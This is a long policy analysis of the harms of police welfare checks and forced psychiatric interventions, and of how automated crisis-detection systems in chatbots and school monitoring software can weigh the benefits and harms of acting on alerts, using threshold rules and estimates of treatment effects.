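*U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026), by the campaign group Campaign Zero, draws mainly on news reports. It found that American police killed at least 1,314 people in 2025, 260 of whom showed signs of mental illness. In 231 of those 260 cases, someone had asked the police to come. Some of the callers were probably reporting violence, so the 231 cases can't all be counted as welfare checks. A separate count, described in Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026), includes 1,201 deaths, at least 116 of them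 after reports of erratic behavior or a mental health crisis.

Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025), in *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, identified 2,454 people whom police shot between 2015 and 2020 in encounters involving mental health symptoms or substance use. Two-thirds of them died. Police had come for a welfare check in 91 cases and for a suicidal or behavioral crisis in 563, or about 109 people a year in total. According to public accounts, 81% of the 2,454 had been violent towards others or threatened to be, while 10% had shown signs only of harming themselves. A clinician or other non-police responder was present at just 1% of the shootings. This doesn't prove that clinicians prevent shootings, because nobody knows how many peaceful visits had a clinician present.

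Shootings are only part of the harm. An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) examined deaths after officers used force that is not supposed to kill, such as restraint. Federal mortality data list no more than a third of those deaths as involving police. In Maryland, police encounters of all kinds led to 143 deaths from 2015 to 2023. Sonia Kumar, a lawyer at the ACLU of Maryland, writes that in at least 24 of these cases, someone had called 911 for help with a medical or mental health emergency.

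Injuries are much more common than deaths. In 16 cities, MindSite News and its partners found almost 5,000 uses of nonfatal force after 911 calls about mental health, or 78 for every person in crisis whom police killed. Some departments count handcuffing or showing a Taser as force, which inflates that ratio. But the deaths include some that didn't begin with a 911 call, which lowers it. In Chicago, Black people are 27% of the population but were involved in two-thirds of these incidents.

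Nobody can turn these counts into a risk per visit, because no national agency counts the visits. Stateline's *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years* notes that the federal government has no comprehensive database even of police use of force, and that The Washington Post stopped updating its count of fatal police shootings in 2025. Reporting to the FBI is voluntary, and the FBI publishes national totals only if participating departments employ at least 80% of officers. In 2025 they employed 78%, according to USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force*. Cities also label calls differently, and "welfare check" can describe anything from a suicide threat to an elderly man who hasn't picked up his mail.

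In Chicago, the share of mental health calls that end in forced hospitalization depends heavily on which calls are labeled as mental health calls. MindSite News reports that officers forcibly hospitalized someone after more than 20% of the mental health calls they responded to. It also reports that the police handle over 100 mental health incidents a day, which would make the share about 6%. MindSite News' *18 Seconds, 16 Shots* puts the city's 911 calls about possible mental health crises at more than 250 a day in 2024, which would make the share 2.5%.

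Most police visits don't end in serious violence. *Who you gonna call* examined police reports about people with psychosis, who are often very ill. Officers used some technique to apprehend the person in 24% of events and restraints such as handcuffs in under 10%, and they arrested 11% of the people. Police can also find someone who isn't being treated. *Mental health and routine police work* cites a Dutch study of crisis calls in which half of the people were out of contact with mental health services.

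### The death of Alexander Taylor

Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old Florida man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, had formed a bond with a ChatGPT character he called Juliet. In April 2025, he came to believe that someone had killed her. When his father, Kent, told him the AI was just an echo chamber for his own thoughts, Taylor punched him in the face, according to WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter*.

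Taylor's father, not software, called the police. According to Futurism's *Suicide By Bot*, he hoped they would keep his son safely locked up. Taylor then took a knife and said he would make the police kill him, so his father called again to warn them. While waiting outside, Taylor told ChatGPT that he was dying that day and wanted to talk to Juliet. It replied with crisis counseling resources, according to the celebrity news site Suggest. When two officers arrived, Taylor charged at them with a butcher knife, and they shot and killed him.

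The police chief told the local station WPTV that the officers had no time to plan a less lethal response, though he also said there had been statements about "suicide by cop" as they were arriving. Kent Taylor says the police treated a mental health crisis as a tactical problem and sent no crisis team. Both may be right. The officers may have had no choice once the knife was a few steps away, but perhaps they could have been sent with a different plan.

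No automated alert reached the police in this case, so it can't be used to measure the harm such alerts do. It is more useful as a warning about what an alert could lead to. Taylor's father knew his son's diagnoses and stated plan, and passed on a warning that few companies could have improved on, but Taylor still died. The case is often told as a story about the danger of chatbots, and it may well be that too.

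### Alarms from phones and cameras

Some devices already call for help without a person deciding to. Recent iPhones and Apple Watches detect what seems to be a severe crash and call emergency services unless the user cancels. In December 2022, this helped rescuers find two people whose car had fallen about 300 feet into a canyon near Los Angeles. The same month, The Colorado Sun reported that skiers' devices had sent 71 crash alerts to dispatchers in one Colorado county over a weekend, and that none involved an emergency. These false alarms took up dispatchers' time but were unlikely to lead to anyone being shot.

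False alarms about guns are more dangerous. In October 2025, software that looks for weapons in camera footage flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old holding an empty bag of chips outside his high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived in several cars, pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. School security staff had already checked the image and canceled the alert, but the principal didn't realize this and asked the school's police officer for help, who called for backup. The staff's correct decision didn't protect Allen because not everyone acting on the alert knew about it.

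Acoustic gunfire detectors carry a similar risk. In January 2024, Chicago officers responding to an alert from one, ShotSpotter, fired at a boy who was setting off fireworks, but missed him. Campaign Zero doesn't count ShotSpotter alerts as calls for service, so its figures for visits that someone requested exclude deaths in encounters that began with an alert.

### Sending help without consent

Many chatbots and school systems refer people to the 988 crisis line, which can send the police or an ambulance. Its counselors are supposed to try the least intrusive options first and send help without consent only as a last resort. The line's administrator has said that fewer than 2% of contacts lead to an emergency dispatch, and callers agree to many of these. But the line receives more than five million contacts a year, so if 0.5% led to a dispatch without consent, there would be more than 25,000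 such dispatches a year.

Counselors send emergency services without the caller's cooperation much more often when callers are in the greatest danger. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) analyzed counselors' reports on 491 calls from people the counselors judged to be at imminent risk. Callers cooperated in staying safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and counselors sent emergency services without their cooperation in about a quarter. The first figure is encouraging because it means most people even in this group will accept help if someone takes the time to persuade them. But the study relied on those reports and didn't follow the callers, so it can't show whether the dispatches saved lives.

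Trans Lifeline, a hotline staffed by transgender people, won't send emergency services unless the caller agrees. It argues that a police visit or a forced hospital stay can be especially dangerous for trans people, and that callers won't speak openly if they fear one. That fear is common. In the 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey, 57% of the 27,715 respondents said they would be uncomfortable asking the police for help.

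Under this policy, a caller who has taken an overdose and refuses an ambulance may die, even though another line would have sent one. The policy could still save more lives overall if it leads enough people to call who would otherwise have told nobody. No study appears to have tested this, and a simple comparison of the two lines wouldn't settle it, because people choose which one to call.

### Responders without police

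Since June 2020, Denver has sent a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some 911 calls instead of police. The program, called STAR, answered 748 calls in its first six months, and none led to an arrest. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne (2022) compared neighborhoods with and without the program, before and after it began. Reports of the minor crimes the program targeted fell by 34%, and violent crime didn't measurably rise.

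Some of that drop may have occurred because no officer was there to write a report, although reports also fell at hours when the team wasn't working. The study measured crime, so it doesn't show whether the people the team visited were less likely to attempt suicide or more likely to get treatment.

Psychiatric News' *Diverting 911 Calls to Behavioral Health Workers Reduces Arrests* (2026) describes a study of clinicians who work inside the 911 center in Austin, Texas. Between December 2019 and February 2025, operators transferred 16,264 nonviolent crisis calls to them. Another 4,365 eligible calls went elsewhere because no clinician was free. Emergency detentions followed 2.4% of the transferred calls and 4.8% of the others. After adjustment for the time and place of the call, transferred calls were 43% less likely to end in a detention and 35% less likely to end in an arrest.

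This is close to a natural experiment, since whether a clinician is free is partly luck. But the researchers had no data on the problems behind the transferred calls, so they couldn't check whether the two groups were alike. Fewer detentions are good only if the people who avoided them did at least as well at home. The Allegheny findings are a reason to hope they did, but the Austin study didn't measure this.

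Programs like these mostly take the safer calls. Boulder, Colorado, limited its team to calls without violence, weapons or crime, and the team made only 246 responses in its first full year, according to the City of Boulder's *2024-2025 Statistical Report*. Most ended without police or a trip to the hospital, but these were also the calls least likely to go wrong with an officer present. Responders face some danger too. POLICE Magazine reports that a man in Tucson, Arizona, kidnapped two social workers who had come to check on him.

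Human Rights Watch argues that sending a clinician along with the police doesn't remove the risk, because officers often keep the power to make decisions and use force. A company that escalates cases therefore needs to know who will respond in each city, since the same alert could bring a paramedic in Denver and armed officers somewhere else.

### People who stop talking

A visit or a hospital stay can also change what people are willing to say afterwards. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been involuntarily hospitalized. Most said it had damaged their trust, and some had since hidden suicidal feelings from clinicians they were still seeing. MindSite News interviewed Cassie, a former Chicago student who was admitted to psychiatric hospitals twice against their will, the second time after a school counselor stepped in. Cassie is now wary of calling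 suicide hotlines.

People who have never been hospitalized can have the same fear. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization, and many believed that admitting even mild thoughts could lead to it. Therapists rarely hospitalize anyone for mild thoughts, so many of these clients probably feared something that wouldn't have happened. Explaining what actually leads to hospitalization might help some of them disclose their thoughts.

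Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, that she was suicidal. Her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in The New York Times in 2025 that Sophie might have kept this from her therapist for fear of being committed. NPR reports that ChatGPT recommended 988, but nobody knows whether Sophie called. Reiley also believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If Reiley is right about both, a chatbot that alerted someone might have saved Sophie, or she might have stopped confiding in it as well.

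The largest of these surveys, by Carrie Lippy and colleagues (2020), covered 2,462 survivors who had contacted the American domestic violence hotline. More than a third had at some point avoided asking someone for help because that person might have to report what they heard. Most survivors whose disclosure had led to a report said the report made things worse. People who contact a hotline may have had worse experiences than other survivors, but they are also the people reporting laws are meant to help.

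Fear of the police can delay help as well as prevent it. Amy Watson, a professor of social work, told MindSite News that people who want to avoid a police visit put off asking for help until the situation is dire. Police then meet people who are more desperate, which makes force more likely and may frighten others into waiting too.

The evidence on students is less specific. Student Privacy Compass warned several years ago that monitoring might make students afraid to search for help on school devices, but had no data on how many it affected. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which included 420 high school students, more than half agreed that monitoring kept them from sharing their true thoughts online. Some of them may only have been hiding jokes or complaints about teachers, and the survey doesn't show how many hid suicidal thoughts.

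Steven Siddals and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most were enthusiastic, but some had felt rejected when they badly needed to talk and received a standard safety message. The interviews predate today's models and the alerts to parents and trusted contacts, so they can't show how people react to a chatbot that may tell someone else.

### Why a system's own data can't show this

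Monitoring software doesn't flag people who decide to say nothing. Suppose 100 students are in danger each year, all of them type something revealing, and the software flags 80. Then the police visit one student's home at night, and other students hear about it. The next year, another 100 students are in danger, but 40 of them type nothing revealing. The software still flags 80% of the other 60, so it flags 48 students instead of 80.

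| | Before the visit | After the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Students in danger | 100 | 100 |
| Type something revealing | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged | 80 | 48 |
| Missed | 20 | 52 |

The number of missed cases has more than doubled, but the schools see only a 40% fall in alerts about students in danger and could easily conclude that students are doing better. Testing the software on typed messages wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it is as accurate on those as before.

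Schools could look for this problem with an anonymous survey that asks about suicidal thoughts and can't lead to a visit. If as many students reported suicidal thoughts as before while alerts fell, students would probably be hiding more. A chatbot company could anonymously survey a random sample of users, asking whether they had held anything back and why.

### How far to trust what people say

Interviews and case reports have no comparison group, and people who felt wronged have more reason to talk to reporters. Memories can also change, especially memories of a crisis.

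People can know some things about their own case without a comparison group. Someone who says "I've never told a therapist the truth since" is describing their own behavior, and is usually the best witness to it. But someone who says "I'd have been fine at home" is guessing what would have happened otherwise, and so is someone who says "I'd be dead if they hadn't come", as Freddie deBoer in effect does about his forced treatment.

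Accounts from people who say an intervention helped them deserve the same weight as the complaints. In 2005, highway patrol officer Kevin Briggs found a young man, Kevin Berthia, outside the railing of the Golden Gate Bridge. They spoke for about an hour and a half, with Briggs mostly listening, until Berthia climbed back. Berthia now speaks publicly about suicide prevention and credits Briggs with saving him. Nobody asked Berthia's permission for the conversation, but it involved no force.

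Richard Seiden (1978) followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This shows that people who survive such a moment usually don't die by suicide later, though it doesn't show how many would have jumped. Intervening at that moment can therefore save decades of life, even if the person resents it at the time.

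Patients are divided over forced hospitalization, and their views can change. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2010) interviewed involuntary patients in 11 European countries. Depending on the country, between 39% and 71% thought a month later that their admission had been right, and between 46% and 86% did after three months. Some may have recovered enough to see that they had needed help, while others may have learned that agreeing with their doctors was the quickest way to be discharged. The angriest patients may also have refused the second interview, which would raise the three-month figures.

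Interviews cannot include people whom police killed on welfare checks or people who died because no one came, so they leave out the worst outcomes of both acting and not acting.

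## How a system can weigh the harm of acting against the harm of not acting

A system that detects a possible crisis has to choose whether to respond before anyone knows what either choice will do. Most systems act when a risk score passes a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much the response helps people in danger and how much it harms everyone else.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a trigger is a true case. Let b be the expected net benefit of acting on a true case, after subtracting any harm the response does to that person. Let c be the expected harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting does more good than harm on average when

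p × b > (1 − p) × c,

which rearranges to

p > p* = c / (b + c).

If acting on a true case does nine times as much good as acting on a false alarm does harm, the threshold for acting, p*, is a 10% probability that the case is true. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in the 1970s. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), doctors seldom use it, partly because its thresholds seem implausible compared with what doctors actually do.

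Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice. The rule works if a "true case" is someone in a certain condition, such as being suicidal. It goes wrong if a "true case" is someone who will attempt suicide, because the attempt then enters both p and b. For a score that predicts the attempt itself, they derive a simpler rule, which is to act when

risk without the response > harm of the response ÷ fraction by which it cuts the risk.

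Suppose a phone call cuts the risk of a suicide attempt by a fifth but causes equally serious harm to one in 1,000 people who receive it. The call is worth making to anyone whose risk is above 0.001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5%. A response that also cuts the risk by a fifth but causes that harm to one in 100 people is worth using only when the risk is above 5%.

The threshold rule fails when b is negative. The response then harms both true cases and false alarms, so no value of p can justify it. The formula can even give the opposite answer. If b = −2 and c = 1, then p* = −1, and a program that applied the formula without checking the sign of b would act on everybody, because every probability is above −1.

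The value of b could be negative, and the Allegheny County study found signs that it was for judgment-call patients in psychiatric hospitals. The rule uses the same b for everybody, so it always puts the people at highest risk first, even though the response may hurt them most. A man who believes that the police are plotting to kill him may be at very high risk of suicide, but sending the police to him is unusually likely to do harm.

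### A police visit or a counselor's call

In the earlier invented example, software that monitors 100,000 students produces 400 true alerts and 4,975 false alarms a year. Suppose 30% of the students in danger would attempt suicide if nobody responded. A police visit averts an attempt in 10% of true cases, after subtracting any attempts it provokes, and seriously harms 1% of the students who were never in danger. For a counselor's call, the figures are 5% and 0.1%. These effects are also invented, and for now one serious harm counts as much as one averted attempt.

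| | Police visit | Counselor's call |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts averted | 40 | 20 |
| Serious harms to false alarms | 50 | 5 |
| Net result compared with no response | −10 | +15 |
| Threshold p* | 9.1% | 2.0% |

The police visit prevents twice as many attempts as the call but does more harm than good, because the software produces about twelve false alarms for every true alert. An alert therefore has a 7.4% chance of being real, which is above the threshold for a call but below the threshold for a police visit.

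The result depends on the weights. If preventing an attempt matters more than about 1.25 times as much as avoiding a serious harm, police visits are better than doing nothing. Above about 2.25 times, they are also better than calls. If the invented effects are right, someone who would accept three serious harms to prevent one attempt should send the police.

A school that can tell stronger alerts from weaker ones can do better by responding to them differently. With equal weights, a police visit is better than doing nothing once the chance that an alert is real passes 9.1%, but it is better than a call only above about 15%. So the school should ignore alerts with a chance below 2%, call about those between 2% and 15%, and consider the police only above that. If it compared police visits only with doing nothing, it would send officers in many cases where a call would be better.

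These sums leave out deterrence of disclosure. Suppose that students hear about the calls, and 30% of the 500 students in danger stop typing or telling anyone anything revealing. The calls then avert 14 attempts instead of 20. Suppose also that a tenth of those 150 silent students attempt suicide when confiding in someone would have prevented it. That adds 15 attempts. The calls now do more harm than good (14 − 15 − 5 = −6), and the best choice is not to monitor at all. (Fewer jokes would also mean fewer false alarms, but those account for only 5 of the harms.)

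On these assumptions, calls stop being worthwhile once about 21% of the students in danger stop disclosing. The interviews and surveys on withheld disclosure make it plausible that some would, but they can't show whether the share is 2% or 40%. A designer who leaves deterrence out of the calculation is assuming that the share is zero.

### Choosing by effect instead of risk

The threshold rule uses one b and one c for everyone. A better system would estimate how much each available response would change the outcome for people like the one it has flagged. If x is everything the system knows about the person, the quantity it needs is

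τ(x) = average well-being with the response − average well-being without it, among people with the characteristics x.

The conditional average treatment effect, τ(x), is the average effect of a response, compared with doing nothing, on people who share the characteristics x. The system would estimate it for each response and pick the response with the largest effect, or do nothing if none is above zero. Because τ(x) is an average, it can't show whether a particular person will be saved or harmed, and a harm-averse objective like that of Richens and colleagues would need further assumptions.

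Choosing people by how much an intervention would help them can select quite different people from choosing those most at risk. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzed an experiment with more than 53,000 New York college students, some of whom were reminded to renew their financial aid. In the first year, the reminders raised the share who applied early from 37% to 43%. Targeting the students least likely to apply did very poorly, and the reminders worked best on those with a moderate chance of applying. Reminding the best-chosen half of the students achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

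*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a model that predicted how long people would stay on unemployment benefits, so that agencies could direct services to those at risk of staying longest. The predictions were better than those of earlier models, but they were mostly unrelated to how much the services helped.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined five randomized trials, on subjects from job training to acupuncture. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the benefit varied widely among people with the same risk. Choosing people by how much the intervention was estimated to help them worked much better than choosing by risk when the estimates were accurate, and usually still worked better when they were somewhat biased. But Sharma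 and Wilder got accurate estimates only by giving their models part of the outcome data in advance, because most of the trials had collected too little information.

The financial aid result also isn't a reason to ignore the highest-risk people in a suicide system. The best simple model in that experiment assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor, which makes the effect largest for people with a 50% chance of applying. Almost everyone's chance of attempting suicide is below 50%, so the same assumption would again put the highest-risk people first. It would also assume that the response helps everybody, which is in doubt.

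*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* also notes that the patients at the highest risk are not necessarily those whom existing treatments are most likely to help. It proposes using risk to narrow down the patients and a separate model to match them to treatments. That seems a sensible compromise while estimates of the treatments' effects are poor.

### Who benefits from hospitalization

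Randomized trials and natural experiments mostly give average effects for groups. Individual-effect models are meant to estimate how the effect varies from person to person. One common kind, the causal forest, divides people into small groups by their characteristics, using splits chosen to separate those who gain a lot from those who gain little. It repeats this thousands of times on random samples of the data and averages the results. Athey and colleagues found that a causal forest gave noisy estimates even with data on tens of thousands of students, and that a simpler model did better.

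Eric Ross and colleagues built a model of this type for psychiatric hospitalization, published in the 2024 volume of JAMA Psychiatry. They used data from 196,610 visits to emergency departments and urgent care clinics between 2010 and 2015 by American veterans who had suicidal thoughts or had recently attempted suicide. Doctors hospitalized the patient after 71.5% of the visits. Mendoza reports in *Hospitalization Following Suicide Attempt May Benefit Some, but Individualized Approach Needed* that 11.9% of the hospitalized patients and 12.0% of the others attempted suicide within a year. After adjusting for recorded differences between the groups, Ross's team found that hospitalization had almost no average effect.

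Results varied widely around that average. Among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, hospitalization was associated with a reduction of 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points in the risk of another attempt, depending on the diagnosis. It was generally not associated with a reduction for patients who had only suicidal thoughts or had made an attempt two to seven days earlier. Sahai-Siddiqui (2025), in *Does Psychiatric Hospitalization Prevent Suicide Attempts?*, notes that patients with depression were an exception and still seemed to benefit two to seven days after an attempt.

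By the model's estimates, hospitalization lowered the risk for 28.1% of patients and raised it for 24.0%. Ross's team calculated that following the model could reduce suicide attempts by 16% and hospitalizations by 13%. They concluded that hospitalization is a reasonable default just after an attempt, but "not a justifiable default approach" for other suicidal patients.

The main threat to these results is hidden confounding, meaning unrecorded differences between the two groups. If doctors hospitalized the patients who seemed most desperate, some of the 24% would really be people doctors had rightly judged to be in great danger. The bias could also run the other way if patients who accepted a bed were more willing to accept help in general. Ross's team tested the model on new patients, but the test could not reveal the problem because the same kinds of doctors had made those hospitalization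 decisions for the same unrecorded reasons.

This problem affects the Allegheny study less, but that study has too few patients to show whom a hospital stay helps. The veterans were also 90% men, with a median age of 53, so nobody should apply the model to a school. Still, most alerts from chatbots and school software are about suicidal thoughts, and Ross's results give little support for making a hospital stay the normal next step in those cases. They also suggest that asking whether someone has made an attempt since yesterday could matter more than a more precise risk score.

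### How accurate suicide prediction has to be

*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) estimated how well software must predict suicide attempts to be worth using. In a simulation of American adults with a primary care doctor, everyone the software flagged got an assessment, followed by either a few phone calls or a course of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a talking treatment. Prediction counted as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in good health.

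| | Follow-up calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cut in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Health care cost per person a year | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed, at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| Positive predictive value needed, for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Positive predictive value needed, for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

These requirements are surprisingly low. The calls would be worth the money even if more than 99 in 100 flagged people did not attempt suicide in the following year. Ross and colleagues point out that American guidelines recommend blood thinners for some heart patients once their yearly risk of a stroke is between 0.6% and 2%. Three existing prediction models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48%. All three met the requirements for the calls, and one also met them for the therapy. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports a similar analysis from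 England, in which extra care for people with severe mental illness and a predicted suicide risk above 1% would save money and slightly improve health.

How accurate a score has to be depends on the response it triggers. This partly resolves the disagreement with Spittal and colleagues, who judged such algorithms too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment.

But the 2021 estimate assumes that false alarms take money and time but do no harm to health. At the minimum accuracy, the calls would prevent about 1.4 attempts for every 1,000 people flagged, so provoking the same number would cancel the benefit. For therapy, the break-even figure is about 8 per 1,000. In Simon and colleagues' trial, which was still running at the time, the self-harm rate was about 8 per 1,000 higher among patients offered skills training than among those in usual care. Those patients were at higher risk and the program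 was not the same therapy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a harm of that size would cancel the benefit of therapy.

Ross and colleagues assumed that treatment cuts risk by the same proportion at every level of risk, and they estimated its effects mostly from data on people who had sought emergency care, often after an attempt. They acknowledged that nobody had tested such treatments on people flagged by software, and recommended pilot studies rather than a large rollout.

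### Predictions that corrupt their own data

Once people act on a prediction, later data no longer show what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose 10% of the students whom some software rates as high-risk attempt suicide in a year, compared with 1% of the rest. If the school then starts sending someone to visit the high-risk students, later data won't show how many of them would have attempted suicide without the visits.

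| Effect of the visits | Attempts, high-risk students | Attempts, other students | How the software looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| They help | 6% | 1% | Less accurate |
| No effect | 10% | 1% | Unchanged |
| They harm | 14% | 1% | Better at telling the groups apart |

An analyst who checked only how well the software separates the two groups would prefer the harmful visits to the helpful ones.

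van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. In their main example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows, and treats only the patients it expects to live longest. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from exactly the patients it was helping. They die sooner, and the model's predictions look even better than before.

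They also prove a result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. If a model is calibrated both before and after people start using it to choose treatments, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect. Good calibration after launch is therefore no reason to think a crisis system is working.

The proofs cover a simple case in which there are two kinds of patients, everyone gets the same treatment beforehand, and the patient population doesn't change. In real schools, accuracy can rise or fall for other reasons, such as a new slang word, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring what happens to the people rather than judging a system by the change in its accuracy.

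Retraining the software on newer data can make things worse. If the visits cut attempts from 10% to 6%, the retrained software may underestimate how much risk these students would face without visits. With a threshold of 8%, the visits would stop and attempts would rise again. If the visits instead raised attempts to 14%, the retrained software would rate the same students as at even higher risk, and the school would be more eager to visit them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this problem, explains that each retrained model changes the data again as soon as someone uses it.

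*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital refuses a scarce life-support machine to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine and they die. After retraining, the model puts their chance at 0%, and the hospital keeps refusing them even if the machines have since improved. Child-protection scores that predict removal from the home carry a similar risk, which Allegheny County reduces by hiding the score from investigators.

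One remedy is to train a model to predict what would happen under each possible response, instead of what will happen in general. This requires a record of which response each person got and why. It also requires data on similar people who got different responses, which a school lacks if it visits every high-risk student.

### Gentler responses and better information

A doctor who is unsure whether to treat a patient can often run a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should leave the patient alone below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between. A crisis system can run a simple test by asking the person.

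Suppose a counselor's question confirms 90% of the true alerts in the school example and rules out 90% of the false alarms. That leaves 360 true alerts and about 500 false alarms, so 42% of the remaining alerts are real. Even police visits would then do more good than harm, averting 36 attempts and seriously harming 5 students. But if half of the students in danger denied it because they feared the consequences, the visits would avert only 20 attempts, and the net result would be no better than calling about every alert without asking.

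Starting with the mildest useful response also limits the harm if the system is wrong. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* recommends pairing such models with "low-cost, low-harm preventive strategies" and testing the combination in a trial. Simon and colleagues' results show why even a mild response needs that test. A system should also allow for a stronger second response, since some people will need more than a call.

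The evidence for seeking consent is better than for most of these options. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* cites a 2016 analysis that pooled randomized trials of ways to reduce compulsory admissions. Advance directives, in which people write down while well how they want to be treated in a crisis, reduced these admissions, but court-ordered outpatient treatment did not. A chatbot could offer something similar by asking users, at a calm moment, whom it should contact and what it should avoid. OpenAI's Trusted Contact already lets users name someone to contact. But few people write advance directives, so a system would still need a default for everyone else.

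Researchers in other countries have also randomly assigned patients in acute crisis to intensive treatment at home. Over the next one or two years, these patients spent fewer days in hospital than the comparison groups and had similar rates of suicide attempts. The trials didn't focus on people whom doctors would have hospitalized by force, but they show that there are options besides hospitalizing someone or leaving them alone at home.

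The Colorado experiment provides some support for keeping the decision with a human, but a reviewer at a chatbot company usually lacks the extra information that the child-protection workers had. Review would help more if the reviewer could ask the user a question or find out who in the user's area would answer a call for help.

These choices can't improve unless someone records the results. A useful record would include what the system knew, which responses were available, which one it chose and why, and what happened to the person over the following year. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach* recommends tracking self-harm, homelessness, imprisonment and general well-being after involuntary hospitalization, and notes that many states don't publish how many people they hold. Records should also cover a sample of people for whom the system did nothing, so that reviewers can find cases it missed.

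For some alerts, the best estimates will leave it unclear whether a call is better than a helpline message. The system loses little by choosing at random in these cases, since nobody knows which option is worse, and doing so allows a fair comparison of the two. It also protects against corrupted data, because among similar people, some always get a call and others a message. To have an 80% chance of detecting the invented benefit of counselors' calls, a trial would need about 23,000 alerts in each group. The district in the example would take more than eight years to get that many, but a company that monitors 5.8 million students and gets alerts at the same rate would take only about two months.

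When randomizing individuals is impractical, researchers can randomly assign whole schools or clinics to use the system or not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of a prediction model. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that it isolates the system's real effect, but warn that such trials can take years and the software may be out of date by the end. A company could reduce that problem by keeping a small random share of uncertain cases in the trial permanently.

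### Prices, lawsuits and control groups

Data can't tell us how much weight to give a night in a cell or a child's fear of the police, and many people will object that nobody can put a number on either. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum wrote of forced treatment that the hard choices are "questions of values, not numbers". But every threshold implies a weighting, whether or not anyone states it. A district that sends the police on every alert in the school example is acting as if a visit does at least 12 times as much good in a true case as harm in a false alarm.

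If designers state how heavily they weigh each harm, people can argue about the weights, and sometimes they don't need to agree on them. Leaving deterrence aside, the counselor's calls are better than doing nothing unless a serious harm matters more than four times as much as a suicide attempt, and few people would weigh it that heavily. The choice between a call and the police depends more on the weights, so the argument about values belongs there. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a term for how the patient weighs the harms of treatment, and a system could use its users' own weights if it asked for them in advance. A designer can rule out some actions entirely, such as strip-searching a child over a joke.

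*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that people may also value helping those in most danger, even if others would gain more. That is reasonable when the response helps, but it doesn't justify giving those in most danger something that hurts them. Sharma and Wilder found that even a policymaker who cares most about the worst-off usually does better by considering how a response would affect people, provided the estimates of those effects are good.

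Liability is a harder problem because it changes what the people running the system want. An institution that can be sued over a missed case but loses almost nothing from a false alarm has its own values of b and c. If a missed case would cost it 1,000 times as much as a needless alert, its threshold is about 0.1%, regardless of how the alerts affect the people who receive them. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes how some hospitals use risk assessments mainly to manage liability, and so admit patients who may not clearly benefit.

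A better formula won't fix that, but lawmakers could protect staff who follow a published rule and record their reasons, or make institutions bear more of the cost of needless interventions. Overly broad protection would excuse negligence, however, and heavy penalties for false alarms would make staff hesitate when someone is about to die. Evidence may also help. A doctor who sends a patient home can now cite Ross's hospital study, though it is unclear how much weight a court would give it.

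The last objection, that it is wrong to withhold help from a suicidal person for the sake of a trial, would hold if researchers knew the help worked and had enough for everyone. *Challenges in Research on Suicide Prevention* accepts that people with acute suicidal thoughts must get standard care even in a control group, but calls it "a step backward" to exclude them from trials. Excluding them means doctors go on treating them without good evidence.

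Most of the useful trials wouldn't leave anyone without help. They could compare a counselor's call with a counselor's visit, or a visit from a police officer with one from a clinician. If a school has enough counselors to follow up only half of its uncertain alerts, drawing lots is at least as fair as starting at the top of an unreliable list. Someone who has described a plan for tonight should not be in a trial that might leave them alone. For everyone else, the trial needs independent monitors who can stop it early if either group turns out to be doing worse.
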